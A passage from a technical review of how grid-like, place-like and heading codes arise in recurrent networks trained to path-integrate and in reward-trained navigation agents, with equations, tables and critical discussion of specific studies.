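where φ is the rat's heading, θᵢ is the cell's preferred direction and κ sets how sharply the cell is tuned. If y and z are the network's outputs for the two kinds of cell, training minimised the cross-entropy

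L = −Σ cᵢ log yᵢ − Σ hⱼ log zⱼ

which is smallest when the outputs match the targets.

After training, the position decoded from the outputs was wrong by an average of 16 cm at the end of a 15-second run, compared with 91 cm for an untrained network. In the linear layer, 129 of the 512 units (25.2 percent) passed the gridness threshold set by shuffled maps. Heading units made up 10.2 percent of the layer and border units 8.7 percent, a small number of units were place-like, and some units belonged to more than one class. The spacing of the grid-like units ranged from 28 to 115 cm and clustered around 47, 70 and 106 cm. Each of these three spacings was about 1.5 times the one below it, much as in the modules of a rat's grid cells. When the team retrained the network 100 times, an average of 23 percent of the units were grid-like, with a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points.

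Grid-like units did not appear without regularization such as dropout. Dropout acts on the linear layer, which receives the LSTM's output and sends nothing back to it. Only the LSTM carries position from one step to the next, so the grid-like units in the linear layer can't be the part of the network that integrates movements. They re-express a position the LSTM has already computed.

Inside the reward-trained agent, the network was still trained on the same kind of targets, and 21.4 percent of its linear units were grid-like. Reward could affect the network only by changing where the agent went, and therefore which trajectories the network trained on. The grid-like units in this agent came from supervised learning, and they don't show that rewarding an agent for reaching goals is enough to produce such units.

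### Coordinates instead of place cells

Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Neural Networks*, used a much smaller network for a simpler task. Its 100 recurrent units received the speed and direction of a simulated animal, and two output units were trained to output the animal's x and y coordinates. Training minimised the squared error plus two penalties, one on large input and output weights and one on the recurrent units' squared activity, which stands in for the energy a neuron uses to fire. The recurrent units' activity also contained random noise.

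Some of the trained units had several fields on a regular lattice, although the training targets included no place cells. The lattice tended to be rectangular in square arenas and was closer to triangular in triangular and hexagonal ones. Other units were active along part of the boundary or in bands, usually parallel to a wall. Most of the rest had stable but irregular activity maps. The boundary units appeared early in training and the grid-like units later, which is roughly the order in which border and grid cells mature in young rats.

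Rats' grid cells form triangular lattices even in square enclosures. Cueva and Wei pointed out that laboratory rats have usually experienced rooms of other shapes, and suggested recording from rats raised in a single square room. They also noted that the lattices in their network repeated only a few times across the arena. A larger network might have produced finer patterns, but with so few repeats it is hard to tell a lattice from a pattern caused by the walls.

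### How the targets can produce a lattice

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019), in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, offered a mathematical explanation for these different patterns. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, developed it further. Their derivation leaves movement out. It considers one unit with an activity map g and asks which map would best help to reproduce the place cells' maps:

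minimise ‖P − ggᵀP‖² + σ(g), subject to gᵀg = 1

P holds the activity maps of all the place cells, one per column, and ggᵀP is the best reconstruction of them from this single unit. The second term, σ(g), penalises negative activity. (It is unrelated to the field width σ above.)

The first term is smallest when g is the top principal component of the place-cell activity, the pattern over the floor that accounts for the most variation. This component depends on the place cells only through PPᵀ, a table of how similar their combined activity is at every pair of locations. If the similarity depends only on the displacement between two locations, the principal components are plane waves, which look like parallel stripes across the floor. The stripes that account for the most variation have the spatial frequency at which the place cells have the most power.

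For place cells shaped like a Gaussian bump, that frequency is zero, which corresponds to a uniform map. The theory therefore needs a target with a surround, such as a difference of Gaussians:

f(d) = α_E exp(−d²/2σ_E²) − α_I exp(−d²/2σ_I²)

Here d is the distance from the cell's centre, and the subtracted bump is the broader one. With widths of 12 and 24 cm and heights of 1 and 0.25, the target is 0.75 at the centre and about −0.07 at a distance of 36 cm. Subtracting the broad bump removes the lowest frequencies, so the power peaks at an intermediate frequency. Stripes with the corresponding spacing explain the targets equally well in any orientation, and so does any mixture of them.

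The penalty on negative activity determines which mixture emerges. Two equal sets of stripes at right angles add up to a square lattice, and three sets 60 degrees apart can add up to a triangular one. If each pattern is scaled to a root-mean-square value of 1, the minimum is −2 for the square lattice, −1.41 for a single set of stripes and −1.22 for the triangular lattice. The penalty therefore affects the triangular lattice least. In Sorscher and colleagues' derivation, the penalty favours triples of waves whose frequency vectors add up to zero. Since these vectors all have the same length, they must form an equilateral triangle.

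The theory explains the earlier results. If the place fields are wide compared with the room, the best frequencies are so low that only stripes parallel to the walls fit, and these combine into square lattices like Cueva and Wei's. With narrower fields and no penalty on negative activity, units form arbitrary mixtures and their maps look blotchy. Sorscher and colleagues place Banino and colleagues' units in this second group, and found that those units scored no higher on gridness than smoothed random noise.

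Banino and colleagues compared each unit with maps whose fields were scattered at random, and 129 units (25 percent) passed. Smoothed noise is probably a harder standard to beat than scattered fields, because smoothing gives the patches a typical size and spacing. These units are therefore more regular than random arrangements of their own fields, but that falls well short of showing that they have the lattice of a rat's grid cell.

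Sorscher and colleagues also removed a wall and let the simulated animal walk out of the training arena. Outside, the activity of Banino and colleagues' units usually froze at its boundary values, whereas biological grid cells keep firing in a spatially informative way. A simpler recurrent network with non-negative units and place-cell targets with surrounds produced regular triangular lattices. The non-negative units raised its gridness scores, and a small penalty on its recurrent weights helped it keep path-integrating beyond the walls.

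### How often grids appear

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, asked how likely a network trained to path-integrate is to develop grid-like units. They trained more than 11,000 networks, varying the recurrent architecture, activation function, optimizer, regularization and especially the targets. They focused on settings close to those that had already produced grids. A network counted as a path integrator if its position error was below 10 cm, and as possibly grid-like if at least one unit had a gridness score above 0.8.

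Most of the networks learned to path-integrate, but few had even one grid-like unit. Networks trained to output Cartesian coordinates, polar coordinates or Gaussian place cells did not develop lattices. Lattices appeared when the target was a difference of softmaxes, in which a broad normalised bump is subtracted from a narrower one. A difference of Gaussians produced them only when its parameters closely matched this target. In a dense search of 1,086 runs within the range where Sorscher and colleagues' theory allows lattices, one run scored better than the difference of softmaxes, but two others with the same settings and different random seeds did not.

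Schaeffer and colleagues also found a mismatch between earlier papers and the code behind them. The papers describe a difference of Gaussians with both heights set to 1, while the code used a difference of softmaxes. With those heights, if one Gaussian is twice as wide as the other, the two cancel exactly at the cell's centre and the target is negative everywhere else, unlike a place cell. Networks trained on the published formula did not develop grids.

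Where grids appeared, their spacing depended on the width of the target fields, so the experimenter had in effect chosen the spacing. Almost every network had a single grid module, whereas rats have several. The team also made the targets more like real place cells, many of which have several fields of different sizes. Networks trained on these targets tracked position as accurately as before but had no grid-like units.

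A 2021 study by Nayebi and colleagues gave a further argument for the networks as models of the brain. Linear regression on the networks' activity predicted recordings from mouse entorhinal cortex almost as well as recordings from other mice did. Schaeffer and colleagues suspected that the regression benefited from the number of dimensions in the activity. They measured this by the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where each λ is the variance along one principal component. The ratio is 4 when four components share the variance equally and 1 when one component has all of it. Architectures with higher ratios tended to predict the mouse data better. A correlation over a handful of architectures is weak evidence, but two other groups found a similar relationship for models of vision and hearing. This is the same problem as with the overly capable decoder, since a rich enough set of signals can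 fit a brain recording without working the way the brain does.

### The reply and the answer to it

Sorscher, Ganguli and colleagues published a reply to the critique in November 2022, which Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) summarize and rebut in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*. By their account, Sorscher's team treated the critique as an accusation of undisclosed fine-tuning and maintained that the theory already explained when grids would fail to appear. The team also defended its claims that Gaussian targets could produce lattices with the right settings, for which it released new code, and that grids were robust to the width of the target fields.

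Schaeffer and colleagues ran the new code and did obtain lattices, but they were square. The network, much like that of Banino and colleagues, had an LSTM followed by a separate layer with 50 percent dropout. When they reduced the dropout or changed the optimizer, the lattices disappeared and path integration was no worse. This confirmed that dropout can shape the layer's activity maps without helping the network to track position. The experiments in the reply used field widths of 11 to 13 cm. Schaeffer and colleagues tested widths of 8 to 20 cm and again found that grids appeared at some widths and not at others, even with networks as large as those in the reply.

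They also challenged the theory's account of triangular lattices. Switching to non-negative units raised triangular symmetry scores, as predicted, but it raised square symmetry scores more, and some units in the same network had clearly square maps. The derivation finds the best map for one unit in an idealised room, whereas real training adjusts thousands of units together and is not guaranteed to reach that optimum.

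The two groups agree more than the tone of their exchange suggests. The published summary of Sorscher and colleagues' 2023 paper lists both non-negative firing and centre-surround outputs as essential, so neither group's results support the idea that path integration alone is enough to produce grid-like units. The groups disagree about whether the extra conditions are natural. In their 2026 review, Dorrell and Whittington don't consider the sensitivity to parameters a fatal problem, because a brain could have the right parameters. They consider the training target a more serious problem, because Gaussian curves fit real place cells better than differences of Gaussians do.

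In the sweeps, thousands of networks tracked position to within 10 cm without grid-like units, so the absence of such units in a navigation agent is not evidence that it has lost track of where it is.

### Path integration without the grid-like units

A network may have grid-like units and path-integrate well without those units doing the integrating. In Banino and colleagues' network, the grid-like units cannot integrate because of how they are wired. It is harder to tell in Sorscher and colleagues' networks, where the grid-like units are recurrently connected and could, in principle, carry position from step to step.

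These networks also show a structure that neuroscientists associate with grid cells. When an animal walks one lattice spacing along either of two grid axes, the activity of a grid module returns to its starting state. The possible states of the module therefore form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Sorscher and colleagues searched a trained network for activity patterns that persist without velocity input, and found that these approximately formed a torus, with each pattern corresponding to a position in the room. The match was closer when they included only the units with high gridness scores. One interpretation is that the grid-like units store the position.

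Schøyen, Lepperød and colleagues tested this in 2023 and concluded the opposite. In the words of their paper's title, "toroidal cells but not grid cells" are responsible for path integration in their virtual agents. Dorrell and Whittington, summarising this work and a related study by Pettersen and colleagues, write that the networks develop a population of band-like units that appear to do the integrating, and that the networks can path-integrate without their grid-like units. A torus in the population's activity therefore does not show that the grid-like units help update it.

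Chu and colleagues explained in 2025 how bands could be enough to track position. The network splits the two-dimensional problem into two one-dimensional ones, with a separate group of units following movement along each of two directions. Each group works like a ring. If the bands are 50 cm apart, moving 20 cm along the group's direction shifts the activity two-fifths of the way round the ring, and moving 50 cm brings it back to where it started. Each unit is therefore active in parallel bands across the floor. The network then adds bands together to form grid-like units, because activity at one spatial frequency helps it match its training targets.

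The brain seems to path-integrate differently from trained networks. In the standard model, each grid cell excites partner cells that respond to the same lattice, but only when the animal moves in a certain direction. These partner cells then excite grid cells whose fields are shifted in that direction. Recordings have revealed both the partner cells and the shifted connections. Selectively disrupting grid cells in mice also made the mice worse at tasks that depend on path integration. Dorrell and Whittington consider the discrepancy between brains and trained networks unresolved. Until someone explains it, evidence that grid cells path-integrate in mice can't be taken as evidence that grid-like units in a network do too.

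Grid-like units can also arise in systems that don't path-integrate. Sorscher and colleagues obtained triangular lattices from a feedforward network that received place-cell activity and no velocity signal, much as Dordek and colleagues had in 2016. In 2019 Mok and Love proposed a non-spatial account of grid cells, based on models of how people learn concepts. Dorrell and Whittington group this account with clustering models in which the lattice comes from dense packing, because equal circles packed as tightly as possible on a flat surface form a triangular lattice. A triangular map can therefore reflect the best way to cover a two-dimensional range of inputs, even when there is no movement to integrate.

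### Grid theory in 2026

Dorrell and Whittington argue that path integration affects how units' maps relate to one another, rather than the map of any single unit. Models that only encode position efficiently can produce triangular lattices, but their units fall into two groups with axes about 30 degrees apart. When the same models also have to path-integrate, the axes align, as they do within a module of real grid cells.

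The gridness score can't detect this because it is computed for one unit at a time. A layer of high-scoring units with mixed orientations would score as well as a proper module. Comparing the units' orientations and spacings would be a better way to look for signs of path integration, but given the results on band-like units, it still wouldn't identify which units perform the integration.

The review attributes the number of modules to the way a model measures the quality of its position code. Ten on-off neurons can mark ten places if each place has a neuron to itself, but up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, places if each has its own combination. Reading out a combination requires a nonlinear step, because every neuron in it is also active elsewhere. A linear measure gives no credit for such codes, and it keeps rewarding a network for separating places that are already easy to tell apart. A suitable nonlinear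 measure stops once two places are distinct enough, so the network improves where its code is still ambiguous. Dorrell and Whittington computed the best non-negative code for each combination of requirements when neurons are scarce:

| Measure of code quality | Path integration not required | Path integration required |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Place cells | One module of grid cells |
| Nonlinear | Cells with several scattered fields | Several modules of grid cells |

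When there were more neurons than places to distinguish, place cells were best in every case. This may matter for artificial agents, which often have hundreds of units and a small arena, although the calculation only identifies optimal codes, which training may not produce.

According to the review, three requirements together explain grid cells: a precise code for position, a way to update it from movement, and biological limits such as low, non-negative firing rates. The review describes it as well established that recurrent networks trained under all three learn grid cells robustly. This is compatible with the results from the 11,000 networks in the 2022 sweeps, because the models it cites add conditions that most of those networks lacked. Some keep the difference-of-Gaussians target. Others require the distance between the activity patterns for nearby positions to be proportional to the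 physical distance between those positions. A 2023 model from Schaeffer's group doesn't use place-cell targets. It was trained directly for a well-separated code that the network can update from movement, and it developed several aligned modules. However, it uses a different set of recurrent weights for each movement, unlike the usual LSTM or GRU in a navigation agent. According to the review, no model that derives grid cells from their function yet reproduces both several aligned modules and the direction-sensitive partner cells found in the brain. Circuit models with hand-designed connections have produced both features, but they don't explain why a brain or a trained network would develop them.

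### Grid-like and place-like units from predicting sensations

All the supervised networks above received position, either as coordinates or as place cells computed from them. In *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, Wang, Morris and colleagues (2026) trained a network without either. At each step the network received a partly masked observation, along with its speed and how far it had turned, and had to predict the next complete observation. The observations were artificial sensory signals that varied smoothly over a 2.2-metre square arena, and the trajectories were random walks.

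The network had 2,048 recurrent units. Half received the inputs directly, and the other half received signals only from other units. Each unit was either excitatory or inhibitory, a constraint known as Dale's law. There were four excitatory units for every inhibitory one. After training, the main network had 307 place-like units and 58 grid-like ones, and most of the grid-like units were in the half without direct input. Place-like units appeared earlier in training than grid-like ones, as place cells appear before grid cells in young rats.

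Wang and colleagues suggest that place-like and grid-like units solve different parts of the task. Filling in masked values means moving a corrupted observation back toward one that could occur at that location, which favours units tied to particular places. Predicting the next observation means moving from one location to its neighbour, and a repeating code is convenient for this. The masking results only partly fit this explanation. When most of the input was masked, place-like units spread to both halves of the network and the grid-like patterns failed to form, even though the network still had to predict the next step.

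The result is firmer for place-like units than for grid-like units. Over ten random seeds, the networks averaged 299.4 place-like units (standard deviation 4.9) but only 30.0 grid-like units (standard deviation 19.2). Wang and colleagues used a gridness threshold of 0.3, and the 58 units that passed are less than 3 percent of the network. In Banino and colleagues' data, 5 percent of shuffled maps exceeded a stricter threshold of 0.37. Chance rates differ between networks, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable, but a count this small is weak evidence by itself. A lattice remains visible when the grid-like units' autocorrelograms are averaged, which is more persuasive. The sweep over 1,000 training configurations used an even looser threshold of 0.1.

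Removing Dale's law reduced the number of grid cells from 58 to 3 and left units whose maps showed stripes or irregular patches. Both numbers lie within about one and a half standard deviations of the average over seeds, so the counts alone don't show that the constraint matters. The change in the maps is better evidence that it does, as is the result of a second alteration, in which each unit could learn its own constant input and none met the criteria for a grid cell. Like most earlier models, the network had a single module.

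Wang and colleagues also removed the movement signal. Grid-like and place-like units still formed, presumably because successive observations change smoothly and reveal how the animal has moved. An agent with a camera receives a similar stream of overlapping views, so it may not need a separate velocity input to develop such codes.

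## Position and heading codes in agents trained by reward

An agent that learns from reward alone is not given the correct answers that the networks with grid-like units were trained on. Its position can often still be decoded from its activity, but the form of the code and how accurately it can be read out depend on the task, the agent's available actions and any extra predictions it has to learn.

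### Position in the memory of maze agents

Mirowski and colleagues looked for position codes in their maze agents in 2016. They divided each maze into 50 to 135 locations and trained a linear classifier to predict the agent's current location from the activity of the agent's last LSTM or, if it had no LSTM, from the features it extracted from the image. Their feedforward and plain LSTM agents received only the camera image and learned only from reward. A more elaborate agent had two LSTMs, also received its velocity, last action and last reward, and learned to predict scene depth as an auxiliary task. The table shows the classifier's accuracy, in percent, for the best-performing agent of each kind.

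| Maze | Feedforward | Plain LSTM | Two LSTMs and depth prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, fixed goal | 64.3 | 88.6 | 95.4 |
| Large, fixed goal | 55.6 | 80.4 | 94.0 |
| Small, random goal | 51.8 | 51.1 | 85.5 |
| Large, random goal | 30.0 | 33.4 | 72.4 |
| I-shaped | 42.2 | 87.8 | 62.3 |

With a fixed goal, training on reward alone produced a position code that a linear classifier could read. Much of this code didn't depend on memory, since the classifier also did fairly well on the feedforward agent, whose features came from a single image. With a random goal in the small maze, the plain LSTM's memory was no more informative about position than the feedforward agent's features, while the classifier reached 85.5 percent accuracy on the agent with depth prediction. Predicting depth teaches a network about the shape of its surroundings without using coordinates, so any help it gave to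 the position code was indirect. The agent's second LSTM and extra inputs may also have helped, and this comparison can't separate their effects from that of depth prediction.

The learning curves come closer to doing so. In the same maze, adding depth prediction to the two-LSTM agent raised the area under its learning curve, a measure of the reward it collected over training, from 45.5 to 71.1. However, the agent with depth prediction also trained on unclipped rewards, which let it distinguish apples from goals.

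In the I-shaped maze the order reversed. The classifier was much more accurate for the plain LSTM agent, but that agent scored 203 points per episode, compared with 269 for the agent with depth prediction. Opposite arms of this maze look almost identical, and diagonally opposite arms require the same actions, such as going straight and then turning left twice. Mirowski and colleagues plotted the LSTM activity so that similar patterns lay close together. The plain LSTM's activity formed four clusters, one for each goal location. In a two-LSTM agent that learned to predict depth and whether it had been somewhere before, the LSTM next to the policy formed only two main clusters, each covering a pair of diagonally opposite arms. They suggest that the other LSTM, whose activity the classifier didn't use, stored the current goal. An agent can therefore have a better policy but a less exact position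 code in the layer that feeds the policy.

### Compass actions and body-centred actions

In 2022 Vijayabaskaran and Cheng studied an agent without memory, so everything its units carried about position came from the current image. It learned by Q-learning, which has no separate actor. The network estimates Q(s, a), the return to expect after taking action a in situation s, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. After each step, the algorithm moves the estimate toward

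r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Suppose the network values a step north at −5. The agent takes the step, pays the 1-point penalty for moving, and arrives where the best action is worth −3. With γ at 0.99, the target is −1 + 0.99 × (−3) = −3.97, so the value of stepping north rises.

The agent navigated a room 2.75 metres wide with a different colour on each wall. In one task, the goal was an unmarked spot that never moved. In the other, a red cylinder marked the goal, and both moved to a new place every ten trials. Compass actions moved the agent one step in one of six fixed directions or turned it to face one. Body-centred actions moved it forward or turned it 60 degrees to the left or right. When both kinds were available, the agent came to choose compass actions more often for the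 unmarked goal and body-centred actions more often for the cylinder.

Vijayabaskaran and Cheng then trained agents that each had only one kind of action and classified the 50 units in the last hidden layer. Place-like units developed in agents that sought the unmarked goal with compass actions, but not in those that sought it with body-centred actions. Egocentric vector units respond when the cue is at a particular distance and direction from the agent's body. They made up the majority of units in agents that approached the cylinder with body-centred actions, and were far less common in those that used compass actions. Agents could learn both tasks with either kind of action, so neither type of unit was essential.

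The action values explain much of this pattern, because the network computes them from these 50 units. As Vijayabaskaran and Cheng point out, the value of a compass action in the unmarked-goal task depends on where the agent is, not which way it faces. Units that respond to a place regardless of heading are a simple way to compute it. The value of going forward depends on heading as well. Just south of the goal, going forward is best if the agent faces north and a mistake if it faces south, and a unit equally active in both cases can't distinguish them. When the cylinder keeps moving, the agent's place in the room is little help in deciding where to go, but a unit that responds to a cylinder on the left is useful for choosing a left turn. Vector units encode the goal in an egocentric frame, but because the goal is in plain view, they are evidence of perception rather than memory.

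The place-like units covered the whole room but tended to cluster around the goal, as place cells do in some animal experiments. The clustering was mild, since the combined activity map had an entropy of 9.035 bits, equivalent to even coverage of about 525 of its 625 points. Perfectly even coverage of all 625 would give 9.288 bits. Increasing dropout to 50 percent produced more place-like units but not more vector units. Dropout also promoted grid-like units in Banino and colleagues' supervised network, so this training setting affected which codes appeared in both cases, even though it is unrelated to navigation.

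For the unmarked goal, agents with compass actions also did better from starting points not used in training, and their advantage grew as room width increased to 5.5 metres. This advantage cannot be attributed to the place-like units alone, because the actions also differed. With compass actions, the same move is correct for all six headings at a location, so the agent has less to learn. Training curves barely changed with room size, so comparing learning speed alone would not have revealed the difference.

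To test which units mattered for behaviour, Vijayabaskaran and Cheng injected random noise into one unit at a time, and then into all units of one type. In agents that sought the unmarked goal with compass actions, noise in place-like units did the most damage in both tests. The single-unit test is more informative, because noise in a larger group can do more damage just by disrupting more units. In agents that approached the cylinder, noise in any single unit was catastrophic, so the vector units were no more important than the rest. Noise also disrupts any other information a unit carries. These tests show that the agents seeking the unmarked goal depended on their place-like units, but not that shifting those units' activity would send an agent to a different place.

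Lin and colleagues also object that in a small room with coloured walls, views from neighbouring spots already look alike. A network can therefore develop place-like units while doing little to compute its location.

### Heading and a platform that never moved

In 2023, Liu and Borisyuk trained small recurrent agents to find a hidden platform in a water maze. The platform was always in the south-east corner, and in the version they studied most, the only landmark was a small poster on the north wall. Each agent could step forward, turn left or right, or do nothing, and earned 1 point for reaching the platform. Its GRU and each later layer had 16 units. Liu and Borisyuk used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an actor-critic method that limits how far each update can change the policy.

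Control agents learned from reward alone, and the others had an auxiliary task:

- Numerical tasks asked for a quantity, such as the distance to the platform or the angle between the agent's heading and east. Most had no significant effect on navigation. The angle to east was an exception and helped throughout training.
- Categorical tasks asked which wall the agent was facing, which quarter of the maze it was in, or whether a left or right turn would bring it round sooner to a given compass direction. They slowed early learning but generally led to better final policies, and the agents almost stopped circling.
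- Bonus rewards encouraged the agent to explore or to stay near the platform. The exploration bonus sped up early learning but did not improve the final policy.

Liu and Borisyuk suspect that a useful task is neither too hard nor too easy. They also checked whether the helpful tasks changed the connection weights in the same direction as reward did. The categorical tasks helped even though they changed the weights in a direction almost unrelated to that of the reward-driven changes.

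These benefits partly depend on the training setting. Liu and Borisyuk deliberately used updates of 1,600 steps, because reward alone generally failed to produce an optimal policy at that size. With 3,200 steps or more, agents learned good policies without any auxiliary task. The extra tasks compensated for a noisy reward signal, which more data per update could also have fixed.

The effects on the units mostly matched what each task required. Liu and Borisyuk scored heading with a version of the resultant length, and place with a measure that is high when the points where a unit is most active lie close together and the points where it is least active do too. Among the categorical tasks, identifying which quarter of the maze the agent was in raised the place score most. Tasks about direction gave the highest heading scores. Both scores levelled off after about 1 million of the 3 million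 training steps, while navigation continued to improve. The agents seem to have had much of the spatial information well before their policies made full use of it.

Agents with higher scores also navigated directly to the platform more often, and the link was stronger for heading than for place. Liu and Borisyuk suggest that this is because the platform never moved. The maze's geometry supports this explanation. If the platform is treated as a point in the corner, it lies somewhere between due east and due south of every spot in the maze. An agent that ignored its own position and always headed south-east would be off by at most 45 degrees, and by about 20 degrees on average across the floor. Heading can therefore largely substitute for a goal direction in this maze, but it couldn't if the platform moved between episodes.

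The correlation also doesn't show that heading units caused direct navigation, because the same auxiliary tasks both raised the scores and improved the policies. The scores also depend on the agents' routes, so a change in the routes could have raised them.

### Position relative to the start in ForageWorld

The agents of Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2025) had no single goal to find. ForageWorld, their modified version of the game Craftax, is an arena of 96 × 96 squares with cows to eat, lakes to drink from and predators to avoid, and its layout changes every episode. At each step the agent receives

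R = 0.1 × (1 + s(health) + s(food) + s(drink) + s(energy))

where s is 1 if the quantity is above 5, −1 if it is below and 0 if it is exactly 5. An agent with all four above 5 gets 0.5 points, and one that is merely hungry gets 0.3. (Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe the reward as positive only when all four are above the threshold, which doesn't match their formula.) Position appears nowhere in the reward, but the main agent's auxiliary loss trained it to predict its displacement from the start.

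After 3 billion steps of training with PPO, the agents explored each new arena in widening loops and then returned to food patches by fairly direct routes. An agent without recurrent memory tended to get trapped in small loops and died much sooner.

Ridge regression on the GRU's hidden state could recover the agent's allocentric position better than chance up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and future, but it could not recover egocentric position. This difference may be due as much to the decoder as to the agent. Converting a displacement (x, y) from world to body coordinates requires sums such as x cos θ + y sin θ, where θ is the heading. A linear decoder can't multiply x by cos θ, so it could fail even if both position and heading were easy to read from the hidden state. The training also didn't require a body-centred position, since the auxiliary loss used world coordinates and Craftax's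 movement actions are up, down, left and right on a map that doesn't rotate with the agent.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues interpret the decoding of future positions as a sign of planning, but a code for the present position could explain at least part of it. An agent near the eastern edge can't go much farther east, so its later movement is likely to be westward. Even if its present and later positions were completely unrelated, each spread in the same way around the centre of the arena, knowing the present position would reduce the RMSE of displacement predictions by 29 percent compared with always predicting no movement. The agents also spent about a quarter of the time asleep and unable to move, which a hidden state that encodes sleep or tiredness would help to predict. To show planning, a decoder would have to outperform one that received only the agent's present position and bodily state.

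Removing the auxiliary loss reduced the linear decoder to chance level for both past and future positions. Performance fell in large arenas but not in small ones, and the agent's movement patterns changed little. Simmons-Edler and colleagues conclude that the agent couldn't encode position from the PPO objective alone, but the result shows only that a linear decoder could no longer recover position. The agent may still have encoded position nonlinearly, and it could also have found its way by other means, such as recognising lakes and obstacles.

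The ease of decoding position can also change without a matching change in behaviour. Removing 90 percent of the network's connections, starting with the weakest, made position easier to decode, but the agents performed about as well as before.

### Which food patch the agent revisits

A decoded position doesn't say where the agent is trying to go. Simmons-Edler and colleagues approached that question through behaviour. They defined a choice as the moment 50 steps before the agent ate at a patch it had visited earlier, and used a logistic regression to predict which patches it chose from its history with each one. The model estimates

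log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where p is the probability that the agent chose the patch, each x is a feature of the patch's history and each b is a fitted coefficient. The ratio p ÷ (1 − p) is the odds, and raising x by 1 multiplies the odds by eᵇ. The regression covered 7,978 observations from five agents.

| Feature of the patch's history | Coefficient | Change in the odds |
|---|---|---|
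| Recency of the last visit | −0.598 | −45% |
| Number of cows seen there | 0.531 | +70% |
| Error in the agent's predicted position there | 0.095 | +10% |
| Rate of predator encounters | −0.093 | −9% |
| Rate of eating there | −0.080 | −8% |
| Time spent there | −0.064 | −6% |
| Rate of drinking there | 0.007 | +1% (not significant) |

The agents favoured patches where they had seen many cows and, according to Simmons-Edler and colleagues, patches they had visited recently. The negative coefficient for recent visits fits that reading if the variable measures the time since the last visit. The other effects were much smaller. The paper describes one of them as a mild preference for patches where the agent had spent longer, which conflicts with its negative coefficient.

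The paper also lists proximity among the influences on the agents' choices, but the regression has no term for distance. A patch the agent visited recently is usually nearby, so the strong effect of recency could be an effect of distance. The model's pseudo-R², a rough counterpart of the share of variance explained, is only 0.12. An agent that wandered locally and ate whatever it came across might also show a preference for recent patches with many cows.

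The regression treats the patch where the agent ended up eating as the patch it had chosen 50 steps earlier. It doesn't test whether the hidden state already encoded that choice. If a decoder could predict the patch from the hidden state at that point, and did so better than one using only position and distance, that would be evidence of a goal code. The ForageWorld results so far show a position code and behavioural preferences, but they don't demonstrate a connection between the two.

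### Position from speed

Reinforcement learning can produce a position code when the reward depends on distance travelled. Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, trained recurrent agents with PPO on a track 200 units long. To earn a reward, the agent had to stop between 95 and 105. It received its speed, a signal for the dark box at either end of the track, a signal for reward and, on half of the trials, a cue inside the reward zone. Its speed varied randomly from step to step, so on trials without a cue it had to add up its movements. Trained agents still stopped in the right place when Hawes and Nolan halved or doubled the speeds, whereas an agent that had learned to wait a certain time would have stopped too early or too late.

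The first two principal components of the network's activity traced a loop, with each point corresponding to a location on the track. Few of the units that contributed most to this loop looked place-like. Their activity typically rose or fell gradually toward the reward zone. While the agent was moving, the network's activity was drawn toward a stable state slightly ahead of its current location on the loop. When the agent stopped without a reward, the activity stayed constant because the network had a continuous line of stable states, one for each location.

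Hawes and Nolan split the agent's matrix of recurrent connections into components, called modes, and ordered them by strength. The two strongest modes carried location. At familiar speeds, a network rebuilt from the five strongest modes earned more than 75 percent of the rewards, but earning more than 99 percent took at least 224 modes. At half the usual speed, a network with 128 modes earned nothing on trials without a cue. The weaker modes corrected errors. A sudden change of speed introduced an error into the location code, which the full network corrected on the next step. Without the weaker modes, the error remained. A decoder can therefore read position clearly from two components, even though the agent's precision depends on connections that those components barely reflect.

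The same division of labour appeared in a two-dimensional maze, where one of five context signals told the agent which zone would be rewarded. This agent received its heading as well as its speed and the nearby boundaries, and could move in any of eight compass directions or stop. Its first two principal components again encoded location and accounted for 66 percent of the variance. Hawes and Nolan analysed only one of the five contexts, so the experiment doesn't show how the network represented different goals.

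Lin and colleagues' maze agent, which has a built-in chain of units, learned to reach a fixed goal from reward and developed units resembling place cells. An LSTM agent also learned a fixed goal from reward in the same maze and succeeded in 93 percent of episodes when it received rich visual input, but its units had no localised fields. When Lin and colleagues moved the goal and trained the first agent further, its fields moved too, so they depended on what the agent was doing as well as on the layout of the maze.

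Lin and colleagues also scrambled the output connections of selected units in a later layer. Scrambling the 32 units with the least spatial information did not hurt performance. When they scrambled the 32 with the most, the agent still usually reached the goal, but its success rate fell by 4.9 percent and its average path lengthened from 1,065 frames to 2,794.

### When reward is enough

The code for position relative to the start in ForageWorld was the only one in these studies that disappeared without an auxiliary loss. With reward as the only training signal, position could still be decoded from Mirowski and colleagues' plain LSTM agents, and place-like units formed in Vijayabaskaran and Cheng's agents. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng also found heading-sensitive units in every combination of task and actions they tried. For heading, an auxiliary loss seems to strengthen a code that reward alone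 can produce.

The difference between ForageWorld and the other tasks may come from how useful a position code is in each. In a fixed maze, the agent can identify a place from its view, and the same place always requires similar actions. On Hawes and Nolan's track, an agent that fails to keep count of the distance misses its reward. ForageWorld changes its layout every episode, and the agent may be able to survive in a small arena by searching locally. The length of the training segments could matter too. Each update used segments of 64 steps, while trained agents ate only about once every 95 steps, so learning may rarely have linked a remembered location to the meal it led to. An auxiliary loss avoids this problem by providing a position error at every step. Training the agent in one unchanging arena without the loss, or with longer segments, would help separate these explanations.

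The influence of the action space is less settled. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng found no place-like units when an agent sought a fixed, unmarked goal with body-centred actions. Liu and Borisyuk's agents had the same kind of goal and actions, but some of their units had compact fields. Some units in Lin and colleagues' agent, which also searched for a fixed, invisible goal, had compact fields too. The agents in both of these studies had memory, which could combine views from several headings into a code for one place. However, only Vijayabaskaran and Cheng required a field to stay in the same place across headings, so some of the compact fields in the other two studies may be responses to a familiar view on a familiar route.

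## What a navigation agent's memory keeps about its surroundings

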